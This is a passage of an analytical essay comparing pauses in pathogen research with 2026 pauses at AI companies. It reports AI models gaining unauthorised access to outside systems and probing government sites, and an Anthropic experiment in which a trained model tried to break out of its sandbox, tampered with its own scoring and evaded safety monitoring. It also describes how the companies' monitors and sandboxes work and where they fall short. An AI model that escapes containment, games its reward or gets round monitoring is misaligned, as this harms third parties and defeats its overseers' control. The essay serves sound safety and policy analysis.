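If each of ten groups has a 10% chance of error, the probability that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 65%. With 30 groups, it would be 96%. To keep the overall risk at 10% with ten groups, each would have to cut its chance of error to about 1%.

Real groups read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues, so they often make the same mistakes. If all ten always made the same judgment, the chance of publication would be only 10%, and in most real cases it is probably between 10% and 65%. However, everyone in the model acts for the common good, whereas Joliot's group also had careers and funding to think about, which makes publication more likely.

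Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can compare evidence with the others, treat their own unusual optimism as a sign of error, or accept a group decision they disagree with, as Fermi did in 1939. If the same ten groups voted and published only when at least six were in favour, the chance of a mistake would fall to about one in 7,000, assuming that their errors were independent.

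Consulting others can spread a secret, however. People who cannot safely do so could imagine how a vote would go, or require a larger apparent benefit before acting. In one version of the model, each of four people should go ahead only if the benefit looks larger than the typical error in their estimates.

The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block something good. If ten reviewers each have a veto and an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless paper, they will block about 65% of harmless papers. A publication board should therefore decide by vote rather than give each member a veto.

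Critics reply that dissenters have often been right, as the online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that a vote could include the public as well as insiders. Ellsberg's leak also differs from publishing a dangerous recipe, because voters needed to know what the papers contained. Someone can usually expose reckless research without explaining how to repeat it.

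### Is withholding worth the trouble?

Other people usually rediscover what someone has withheld. Groups in Paris and New York found neutrons from fission within weeks of each other, and the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed them too. Two teams altered H5N1, and two AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography. Staff at an American magazine, the *Progressive*, worked out how a hydrogen bomb works when only four governments were thought to know. The two AI companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

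This means secrecy mostly gives defenders time, which is valuable if they use it. Suppose, for illustration, that hostile groups have a 3% chance each month of rediscovering a weakness. An organisation that replaces its cryptography in seven months faces a 19% risk that they find it first, while one that takes five years faces an 84% risk. Withholding the discovery is therefore much more useful when the remedy is quick.

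Even a careful announcement can shorten the delay. It confirms that there is something to find, which is an idea hazard, and people who know more may add hints. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told readers to assume the problem affected two very widely used families of cryptography. His hint probably helped attackers little, since they would have looked there anyway, and defenders learned from it what to replace first.

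A harder objection is that defenders may need the details. People checking wild viruses for danger have to know which mutations to look for, and in 2012 they worked in many countries. Cryptography is an easier case because system owners only need to know that a replacement exists. Fewer specialists need to study the weaknesses, and governments and companies can brief them privately.

The record of reviewers is not reassuring. The biosecurity board reversed its unanimous position by a 12-to-6 vote about three months later, and the 1940 plutonium paper was more important than its authors recognised. Reviewers may also gain from secrecy. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders gain status from what they alone know. These are reasons to include outsiders and to require a board to reconsider old decisions. They are weaker reasons to let authors decide alone, since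 authors usually gain from publishing and make mistakes too.

Secrecy also hides errors, because fewer people can check a result. How much this matters depends on the claim. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a complete attack is easy to verify, since anyone with the code can run it. A subtle improvement to an attack is harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts must still check that it proves the right statement. A few independent specialists can do these checks confidentially, and British officials have confirmed that the December discovery exists, but ordinary readers still have to trust them.

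### When withholding can replace a pause

Withholding publication does not prevent accidents, so secrecy can only supplement a pause on experiments that would create a pandemic virus or a living mirror bacterium.

It can replace a pause when the work creates nothing physical that could escape, few people know the result, and defenders can finish protecting themselves before others are likely to rediscover it. The December cryptography findings come close to meeting these conditions. They fall short mainly because many organisations will probably take much longer than Anthropic and OpenAI to switch, and data that adversaries have already copied will remain exposed.

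The findings also show that access to an AI model may need to be restricted as well as the paper, because a model that found a weakness once could find it again for anyone allowed to ask. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore tightened security around their most capable models and are strengthening the safeguards that stop models from helping to develop such attacks. Withholding the paper achieves little if those safeguards fail.

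Researchers can consider most of this before they start. A funder could ask who would need the results if an experiment succeeded, and whether a secure way to reach those people already exists. In the H5N1 case, health agencies in many countries needed the details, and nobody had a way to send them securely. If the funder had asked in advance, it would have had good reason to delay the experiments until someone built a secure system for sharing the results.

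## What happened when AI companies paused, and does the case from biology carry over?

People asked AI companies to pause long before any of them did. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Many prominent AI researchers signed it, but no leading company stopped.

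In October 2025 the institute organised a Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for developing it and a broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and keep control of it. This replaced the letter's fixed period with a condition for ending the ban, but the condition was vague. Alta Charo's complaint about the "societal consensus" on gene editing applies here too, since nobody said how to tell when a consensus exists.

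The pauses companies made in 2026 were much smaller than either proposal. They lasted days or weeks, and each stopped only part of one company's work.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models on any research job that could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. Staff then reviewed the jobs one by one, restarting some under new controls and redesigning others. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, and so was much of the work on Astra, the forthcoming model that might have critical cyberattack skill.

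Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that work on customer products continued. The company's own Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing if a model reached the "Critical" threshold. That trigger was unusually clear on paper, but it was less clear whether Astra had met it. Forlini writes that it had, whereas OpenAI said only that it "may meet" the threshold. Pausing despite the doubt was sensible, because the first proof of a dangerous capability may be an accident. But OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and a company is only weakly bound by a commitment it can rewrite.

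The jobs that restarted had to meet new isolation requirements. Any job that runs code written by a model now needs a stronger sandbox. OpenAI also cut riskier jobs off from the internet so that breaching one part of the system should not by itself open a route out. It is investing in using its own models to continuously attack these barriers in simulation.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Before the summer, it concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, but it now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, which is a word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a detection. If it looks like a serious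 breach, staff should stop the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI estimated that the safeguards use extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting it, and it is a large part of reinforcement learning because the model has to attempt each task before training can reward it. Over a year, a 20% overhead uses as much computing as about ten extra weeks of running the same models. The safeguards could therefore take up more computing time than the two-week halt that made time for them.

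The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models, according to OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*. But an Associated Press story carried by KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, places the decision hours after the company disclosed on 25 September that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI announced the pause several days after it began. Outsiders could not check even the starting date.

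OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that by 2 October the company had restarted reinforcement learning, after tightening security and barring internet access during frontier training. Unlike the influenza pauses, which ended with new review procedures, this pause ended with a change to containment, but OpenAI alone decided whether the change was enough.

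During the halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more formal condition, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI accepts that it cannot yet make one as rigorous as theirs, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

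### Anthropic's pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In mid-August, according to Axios, it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

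Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused some work after all. It stopped outside organisations from testing the cyberattack skills of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests too. For several weeks, it also switched off its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Most of this training had restarted by the end of August, with a new system to catch escape attempts. Some environments stayed off until staff could review them by hand.

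An earlier halt got less attention. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month, because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as rewarding a model for cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It set "strict exit criteria" for each team to meet before returning to its old work, and says most teams had met them by early summer.

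The freeze is good evidence that people can develop better safeguards while work is stopped, since a tenth of the material turned out to need fixing. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and models still misbehaved in tests that summer.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining of its next model from November to January. The company planned to spend the time mainly on alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend, and on guarding the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Amodei also held back general release of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research meant to make later models more capable.

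A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Both points are reasonable, and outsiders cannot tell whether the pause changed Anthropic's plans without knowing what it had planned for December.

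| Pause | What stopped | How long | What restarting depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Stronger isolation and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments; some cyber tests | Several weeks | Automatic detection of escape attempts; manual review of some environments |
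| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days | The company's confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Better security for the weights and better alignment |

The conditions in the last column are about safety rather than paperwork, unlike those of the US biology suspension of 2025. But none of the conditions in the column gives a level that an outsider could measure.

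### How much time did the pauses buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's November delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the group thinks this is slightly too low. Even so, a six-week delay seems to postpone dangerous capabilities by less than a tenth of its length.

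Anthropic delayed pretraining but did not stop its research. Staff can still run experiments, improve their training methods and apply reinforcement learning to models they already have. When pretraining starts in January, they can use what they learned during the extra six weeks.

The 14-day wait could matter more because it would apply to every new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up as AI research accelerated, AI would fully automate that research about two weeks later than otherwise, and become able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models might make AI extremely capable. Six waits add up to 84 days, so Lifland's lower figures imply that much of the work would continue during each wait, probably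 with the help of the previous model.

Häggström thinks this is hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who offers to slow down to 85 when the only safe thing is to stop. Drivers can safely keep going if they can stop within the distance they can see, so whether the comparison holds depends on how well companies can foresee trouble. The evidence on that point favours Häggström. In a later assessment of its summer incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such severe misalignment.

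The 2-to-3-day figure illustrates the general objection that progress catches up after a pause. In the milder case, the rest of the field's work continues, so the paused stage soon makes up the lost time. In the more worrying case, chips and ideas accumulate during the pause, and developers then make a larger jump than they otherwise would have. Dangerous capabilities would arrive at nearly the same date but more suddenly, with fewer intermediate models for safety researchers to study. A delay as short as Anthropic's leaves little time for chips and ideas to accumulate, but the danger would grow with a longer pause if chip production and research continued.

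Catching up also reduces the downside of a pause. If the pause delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days, it presumably delays useful ones, such as help with drug discovery, by about as little. Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff get six weeks to improve security before the next model exists. Such a pause would do almost nothing to slow AI down, but it could still be well worth it if staff complete safety work they would not otherwise have finished in time. Axios quotes Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, making a similar point about OpenAI's August pause. She said that what matters is whether companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not how long the delay is.

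Amodei described six weeks as very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is consistent with Lifland's estimate, because releasing a model late can lose a company customers even if AI as a whole advances almost as fast.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, objected to how companies decide to pause. Commenting on the summer's halts in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), he called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic's November delay partly met his objection, since no incident forced it, but the company still chose the timing and length by itself. Adler also said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. This was somewhat harsh, because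 stronger sandboxes are preventative, and Anthropic's new system for its cyber tests blocks a suspicious action before the model can carry it out.

### What AI development shares with pathogen research

Both kinds of research can harm people who never agreed to take part. Forlini reports that the July incident affected four services besides Hugging Face. Anthropic's models gained access to the real systems of three organisations between April and July, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). These organisations were in much the same position as a bus passenger who catches a virus from a laboratory worker. Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson argue that research ethics should protect the public, and not only the people inside an experiment, and their argument applies to these organisations just as well.

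Containment lags behind capability in both biology and AI, and AI companies acknowledge this. Anthropic found that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence in its tests and had mostly reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It called identifying the most concerning behaviour before release "unsettled science".

Like quarantine in an influenza laboratory, OpenAI's new monitoring does nothing about a breach that goes undetected, because its 30-minute deadlines begin only once the system detects something. Isolation is more valuable because it works even when nobody has spotted the breach.

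In both fields, researchers also often learn how dangerous something is by making it. Virologists could not be sure that H5N1 would spread among ferrets until they had a virus that did. OpenAI could not assess Astra's cyberattack skill until much of the model's training was complete. A pause that starts at that point resembles the influenza halt of 2012 more than the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974, because the dangerous thing already exists. A thief could copy a model's weights even if all training had stopped, so Anthropic was sensible to spend part of its delay on security.

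The evidence about accidents is almost the opposite in the two fields. In biology, the disputed experiments have caused no known escapes, but critics fear them because a single escape could kill millions. AI companies had several containment failures within months, but the harm was limited to intrusions into computer systems. The premise that existing containment is unreliable is therefore much easier to support in AI. The premise that a failure could cause mass harm rests on forecasts about more capable models, as it once rested on forecasts about recombinant DNA. There is more evidence for the AI forecasts than there was for the fears of 1974, since AI models have already done things on other people's systems that their developers did not want. But those intrusions were far from catastrophic, and no one can estimate from the record so far how likely the worst outcomes are.

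### Safety research that needs capable models

AI research differs from virus research because AI models can help contain other models. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Anthropic already uses unreleased models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes so that staff can fix them. Amodei argues that AI systems will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

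Safety researchers also need capable models to study. Anthropic reports that cheating in training becomes harder to monitor and prevent as models advance, so a remedy that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one. During a long pause, researchers could end up perfecting solutions to problems that the next model will not have. Biologists had a similar problem after Asilomar, when strict rules delayed the experiments that would have measured the risk.

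The risk of stopping safety research is a good reason not to halt all work with frontier models, but a weak reason not to delay the next model, because researchers can keep studying the models they have. A company can also pause other work for longer than safety research. During its August pause, OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs into the new secure environments first so that they could restart before other work. Safety research will sometimes be hard to distinguish from other work, since a better method for finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, but even a rough distinction lets most safety research continue.

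Relying on AI to make AI safe is also somewhat circular. A company has to know that a model is trustworthy before letting it guard other models, but the research is still trying to find out whether models are trustworthy. Lifland calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous", and he doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system. Ordinary security testing avoids most of the circularity because people can check the result. If a model reports a hole in a sandbox, an engineer can confirm it, but a model's report that another model has good intentions is harder to check.

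### Rivalry between companies

Few companies were involved in recombinant DNA research in 1974, and NIH paid for most of it. But frontier AI belongs to companies that compete for customers, investors and staff. Anthropic announced its pretraining delay eleven days after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

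In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to make a coordinated slowdown possible.

Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practice, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits this works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that if even the best company's practices are inadequate, the race speeds up and the public gets too little safety in return.

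The events of 2026 fit parts of both accounts. Anthropic disclosed its summer pause within two weeks of OpenAI's, and Nolan describes the companies as competing to seem the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused. Companies may therefore pause to keep staff but resume quickly to keep customers. That would help explain why their pauses lasted weeks, while the first influenza pause lasted a year and the second more than three years.

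Pauses in virology and AI also differ in how much useful work they interrupt. In virology, a narrow pause can stop the most dangerous experiments and leave nearly all vaccine research alone. A frontier AI model is one system with many uses, and the training that makes it better at attacking computers may also make it better at defending them or at designing drugs. Stopping that training to avoid the danger would also give up those benefits.

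Companies did pause some narrower kinds of work: reinforcement-learning environments with known flaws, jobs that could reach the internet, and the use of brand-new models to improve later ones. The case from biology supports these pauses fairly well, because each covers work that carries an unusually large share of the risk and can be stopped with little loss. It gives much less support to stopping AI development as a whole. Someone who favours that has to argue that the possible harm is so large, or so irreversible, that even great benefits should wait. That argument is closer to the case against mirror life than to the case against ferret experiments.

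### Are deliberately misbehaving models AI's gain-of-function research?

Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave so they can study the causes and test remedies. They often call such a model a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Like gain-of-function research, this work creates something worse than what they started with in order to learn how to prevent harm.

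In one example from its August account, Anthropic suspected that bad behaviour elsewhere came partly from training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. To test this, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 flawed environments from its real training. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems, interfered with its own scoring and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

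The experiment is useful because it compares the model before and after training, whereas a real incident usually has more than one possible cause. The result gave Anthropic a reason to keep spending money on checking its training tasks. It does not prove that cheating caused the summer's incidents, and Anthropic says it doubts that cheating was the only cause.

Fouchier and Kawaoka gave a virus a new ability in the ferret studies, whereas Anthropic's experiment mainly changed what a model was inclined to do with abilities it already had. The danger depends on both ability and inclination, so a badly behaved model of modest skill is fairly safe to study, while applying the same training to the most capable model available would be much riskier. Anthropic used a model from its Opus class rather than the more powerful Mythos class.

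Containment was also easier, because a second AI model simulated every outside system and the attacks reached nothing real. Virologists cannot simulate ferrets well enough to learn whether a new virus will spread between real ones. But the argument for exempting computational work from the US pathogen policy applies less well to AI, because the trained model is itself the hazard, and it is a file that someone could steal or connect to real tools by mistake. Deleting the file after the research removes the hazard only if nobody has copied it.

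Lipsitch and Galvani asked whether safer influenza research could bring the same benefit, and the same question applies to AI research. Smaller models are the obvious substitute, and they are cheaper. But a small model may not go wrong in the way a large one does, just as ferrets are imperfect stand-ins for people. Researchers could reasonably start with small models and move to larger ones only when the question can't be answered with small ones. The flawed tasks in Anthropic's experiment had also come from ordinary training, so forbidding the experiment would have left the hazard in place and removed a way of understanding it.

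Tests of dangerous abilities more closely resemble the disputed virus experiments. Companies and outside evaluators run a model with reduced safeguards against misuse to find out how much damage it could do. Anthropic says cyber tests are unusually likely to produce the kind of behaviour seen in its incidents, because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles and evaluators run them many thousands of times. The intrusions Anthropic reported in July happened during tests of this kind, not in the experiment with the deliberately misbehaving model.

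Anthropic restarted its outside cyber tests after asking evaluators to follow stricter rules. By default, the tests should have no internet connection. Evaluators should check the isolation before each test begins, and a monitor should end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

Pausing these tests for long while training continued would be a mistake, because the company would be building more capable models while knowing less about them. Virologists who stop a ferret experiment do not face this problem, since the virus they would have made does not exist. If an AI company can't yet test its models' most dangerous abilities safely, it should hold back the next model until it can.

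## Would a pause hold, or would the work move elsewhere?

The displacement argument against pauses starts from the fact that when a company holds back its next model, a laboratory stops an experiment, or a government stops funding one, others can continue their own work. A pause binds only the people who agree to it and those its organizers can punish, who are usually the more careful researchers. Others who still want the results, and have the money and skill, do the work themselves, perhaps with worse containment. The total risk may therefore rise even though less research takes place overall.

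Suppose a fraction *d* of the paused work moves to laboratories that are *k* times as likely to have a serious accident. The pause raises the total risk if:

*d × k > 1*

If the laboratories that take up the work are five times as dangerous as the ones that paused, the pause increases the total risk once more than 20% of the work moves. If they are twice as dangerous, more than half would have to move. Work that those laboratories would have done anyway doesn't count toward these shares, because the pause didn't cause it.

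### Two rivals who would both rather stop

Displacement is hardest to prevent in a race. In a hypothetical example, two developers, A and B, both prefer pausing together to continuing together. Each would most like to continue while the other stops, and would least like to stop alone. The table gives illustrative values for these outcomes, with A's value first in each pair.

| | B pauses | B continues |
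|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose whether to pause. If B pauses, A gets a payoff of 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 1, although both would have got 3 if they had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI race.

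Exchanging promises does not help, since each side has the same reason to break its promise as it had to continue. Verification can help. Suppose each side has a probability *q* of catching a cheat early enough to restart its own work without falling behind. A cheat who is caught gets 1 instead of 4, so cheating on an honest partner is worth 4 − 3*q* on average. That is less than 3, the value of honouring the pause, whenever *q* is above one third. With an 80% chance of detection, the payoffs become:

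| | B honours the pause | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A honours the pause** | 3, 3 | 0.8, 1.6 |
| **A cheats** | 1.6, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

If B honours the pause, A's best choice is now to honour it too. But if A is sure that B will cheat, A still does slightly better by cheating. So verification doesn't guarantee a pause, but it reduces how much A and B need to trust each other. Here A should honour the pause if it thinks B is more than 12.5% likely to do so. If detection were only 50% likely, that threshold would rise to 50%.

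The dilemma also depends on each side gaining more by continuing alone than by pausing together. If continuing alone were worth 2 instead of 4, each side would choose to pause as long as the other did, even without inspectors. Making a living mirror bacterium is probably like this, because one that spread would harm its makers along with everyone else. By contrast, a virologist who continues alone gains papers and grants. An AI company may gain a large part of a very valuable market, and a government may hope for a military advantage.

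### Did the influenza pauses move work abroad?

Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), of the US National Defense University, apply the displacement argument to pathogens in *Dual use and gain-of-function research*. They warn that American restrictions cannot bind other countries and may give adversaries an opportunity, but they offer no data showing that an earlier pause had this effect. There seems to be no published evidence that the 2012 or 2014 pause moved pathogen research abroad.

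The 2014 pause did not send coronavirus research to Wuhan. NIH helped pay for research there during the pause, but the grant began in mid-2014, months before the pause started.

Both pauses also left fewer ways to move the work elsewhere than the argument implies. The scientists who signed the 2012 moratorium worked in several countries. The 2014 pause covered every US agency, although only the health department had funded the ferret experiments. Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that including every agency removed any impression that another agency could pay for what the health department could not.

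Some work may have moved elsewhere after the 2014 pause, despite the lack of evidence. The pause halted so few projects that any shift would have been small and hard to separate from the general growth of Chinese science. Giordano and DiEuliis want a global oversight body and an international registry of gain-of-function studies. A registry would at least help count the experiments that start elsewhere after the next pause.

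Private funding is a more obvious route. The 2026 US policy says that stopping privately funded work would take a new statute. Epstein, writing about the 2024 policy, thought that new regulations under existing law could also stop it. The government has asked a working group to look at the options, and it warns institutions without federal funding that they may lose future grants and contracts if they neglect oversight. That warning matters to a university, but not to a company that never intends to apply for federal money.

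The policy does close one route for moving risky work abroad, by forbidding federal agencies to fund life-science research in countries such as China. DiEuliis and Giordano (2022) had raised this issue in *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World*, asking when the United States should do gain-of-function work in countries with weaker safety rules. But the ban also gives up some influence over foreign laboratories, which have to accept American conditions when they take American grants.

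### The embryo-editing norm and its breach

Heritable embryo editing makes genetic changes that the resulting child can pass on. Some countries allow scientists to edit embryos in the laboratory, but there is a broad norm against using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. In a 2020 survey of national policies, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that of the 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited this, a few with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it.

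In November 2018, news broke that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited human embryos anyway, to try to make them resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. A third child was born later. China had guidelines against the practice but no serious penalties, and several American scientists had known something about his plans but didn't stop him. As with the unilateralist's curse, one person's decision to go ahead was enough.

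He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. No journal published his paper on the twins. China then changed its criminal law to cover implanting edited embryos. In the seven years after the announcement, nobody was known to have repeated the experiment. China did not become a refuge for work that other countries forbade, although someone applying a simple version of the displacement argument might have expected it to.

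Private investors have since begun to test the norm. In 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, and said it would go further only if the research supported doing so. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had looked at countries where the procedure would be legal, including the United Arab Emirates. In the United States, a budget provision stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, even if it is privately funded. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing.

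A company that looks for a more permissive country is trying to move the work elsewhere, though it has not yet started a pregnancy. The norm has held well enough for its purpose, since one breach put three children at risk and left everyone else unharmed. But even one breach would be too many for a norm restricting work on a virus that could start a pandemic from a single escape.

### Why some restraints last

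A pause is easier to maintain when a few people control something that everyone in the field needs. A researcher who ignores the pause still needs money, skilled staff, equipment and somewhere to publish, so funders, journals and suppliers can hold back people who never agreed to stop. Mirror life is a good candidate for a pause because making a mirror cell would probably take hundreds of millions of dollars and several rare kinds of expertise. Altering influenza viruses is a worse candidate because the methods are well known and many laboratories could use them.

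Human cloning is an example of lasting restraint. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, but nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person, even though no binding worldwide treaty forbids it. This is only moderate evidence that norms can restrain research, because people lose little by giving up a procedure that is difficult, dangerous for the child, and wanted by few.

Weapons are a harder test of whether a pause would hold. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and an international ban with no inspectors took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility and killed more than 60 people. One side had stopped while the other continued, as in the top right corner of the first table. However, American officials had seen little military use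 for the weapons, so the United States gave up less by stopping alone than the table suggests.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's sites, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. Verification kept the treaty going for three decades, but it could not stop either side from leaving. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

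### Anthropic's call for an option to pause

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for governments and companies to build the means for a slowdown that each participant could verify. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark, argues that AI may soon be able to design and train its own successors. By May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase. If AI takes over the remaining steps in its own development, it could advance faster than people can check it.

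Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of stopping, but did not propose doing so at once. They expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let "the least cautious actors catch up". One company could pause alone immediately, they wrote, but this would mainly change who was in the lead.

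A pause would need several well-funded companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions. It would also need rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions are met. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips involved have many other uses. An inspector who finds a building full of these chips still has to determine whether they are being used to train a new model or to run an existing one for customers.

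Some methods might help inspectors verify a pause. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, have found that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if its operator reports enough information. An inspector could then rerun a sample of a company's declared work and compare the results. This would expose false declarations but would not reveal undeclared data centres.

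Amodei proposed in September that outside evaluators should have ongoing access to work inside companies, similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks, and committed Anthropic to hosting such a team whatever its rivals did. Such evaluators could tell competitors whether a pause was real, which outsiders could not judge during the company pauses of 2026.

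The supply of chips offers another check. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, points out that a few companies design most advanced chips and that TSMC of Taiwan dominates their manufacture. He considers a pause infeasible without monitoring that supply chain. This concentration makes monitoring more plausible than in biology, where nobody controls a comparable bottleneck for altering a virus. Inspectors would still have to account for the many chips that companies have already installed.

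### What the July statement asked for

Nearly eight weeks later, on 28 July, employees of rival companies made a similar request in *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

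The statement did not ask any company to slow down, set a limit on AI's abilities or say what should trigger a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option of pausing later. This made the statement easier to sign, but it also means the signatures are evidence of support for preparing, not for stopping.

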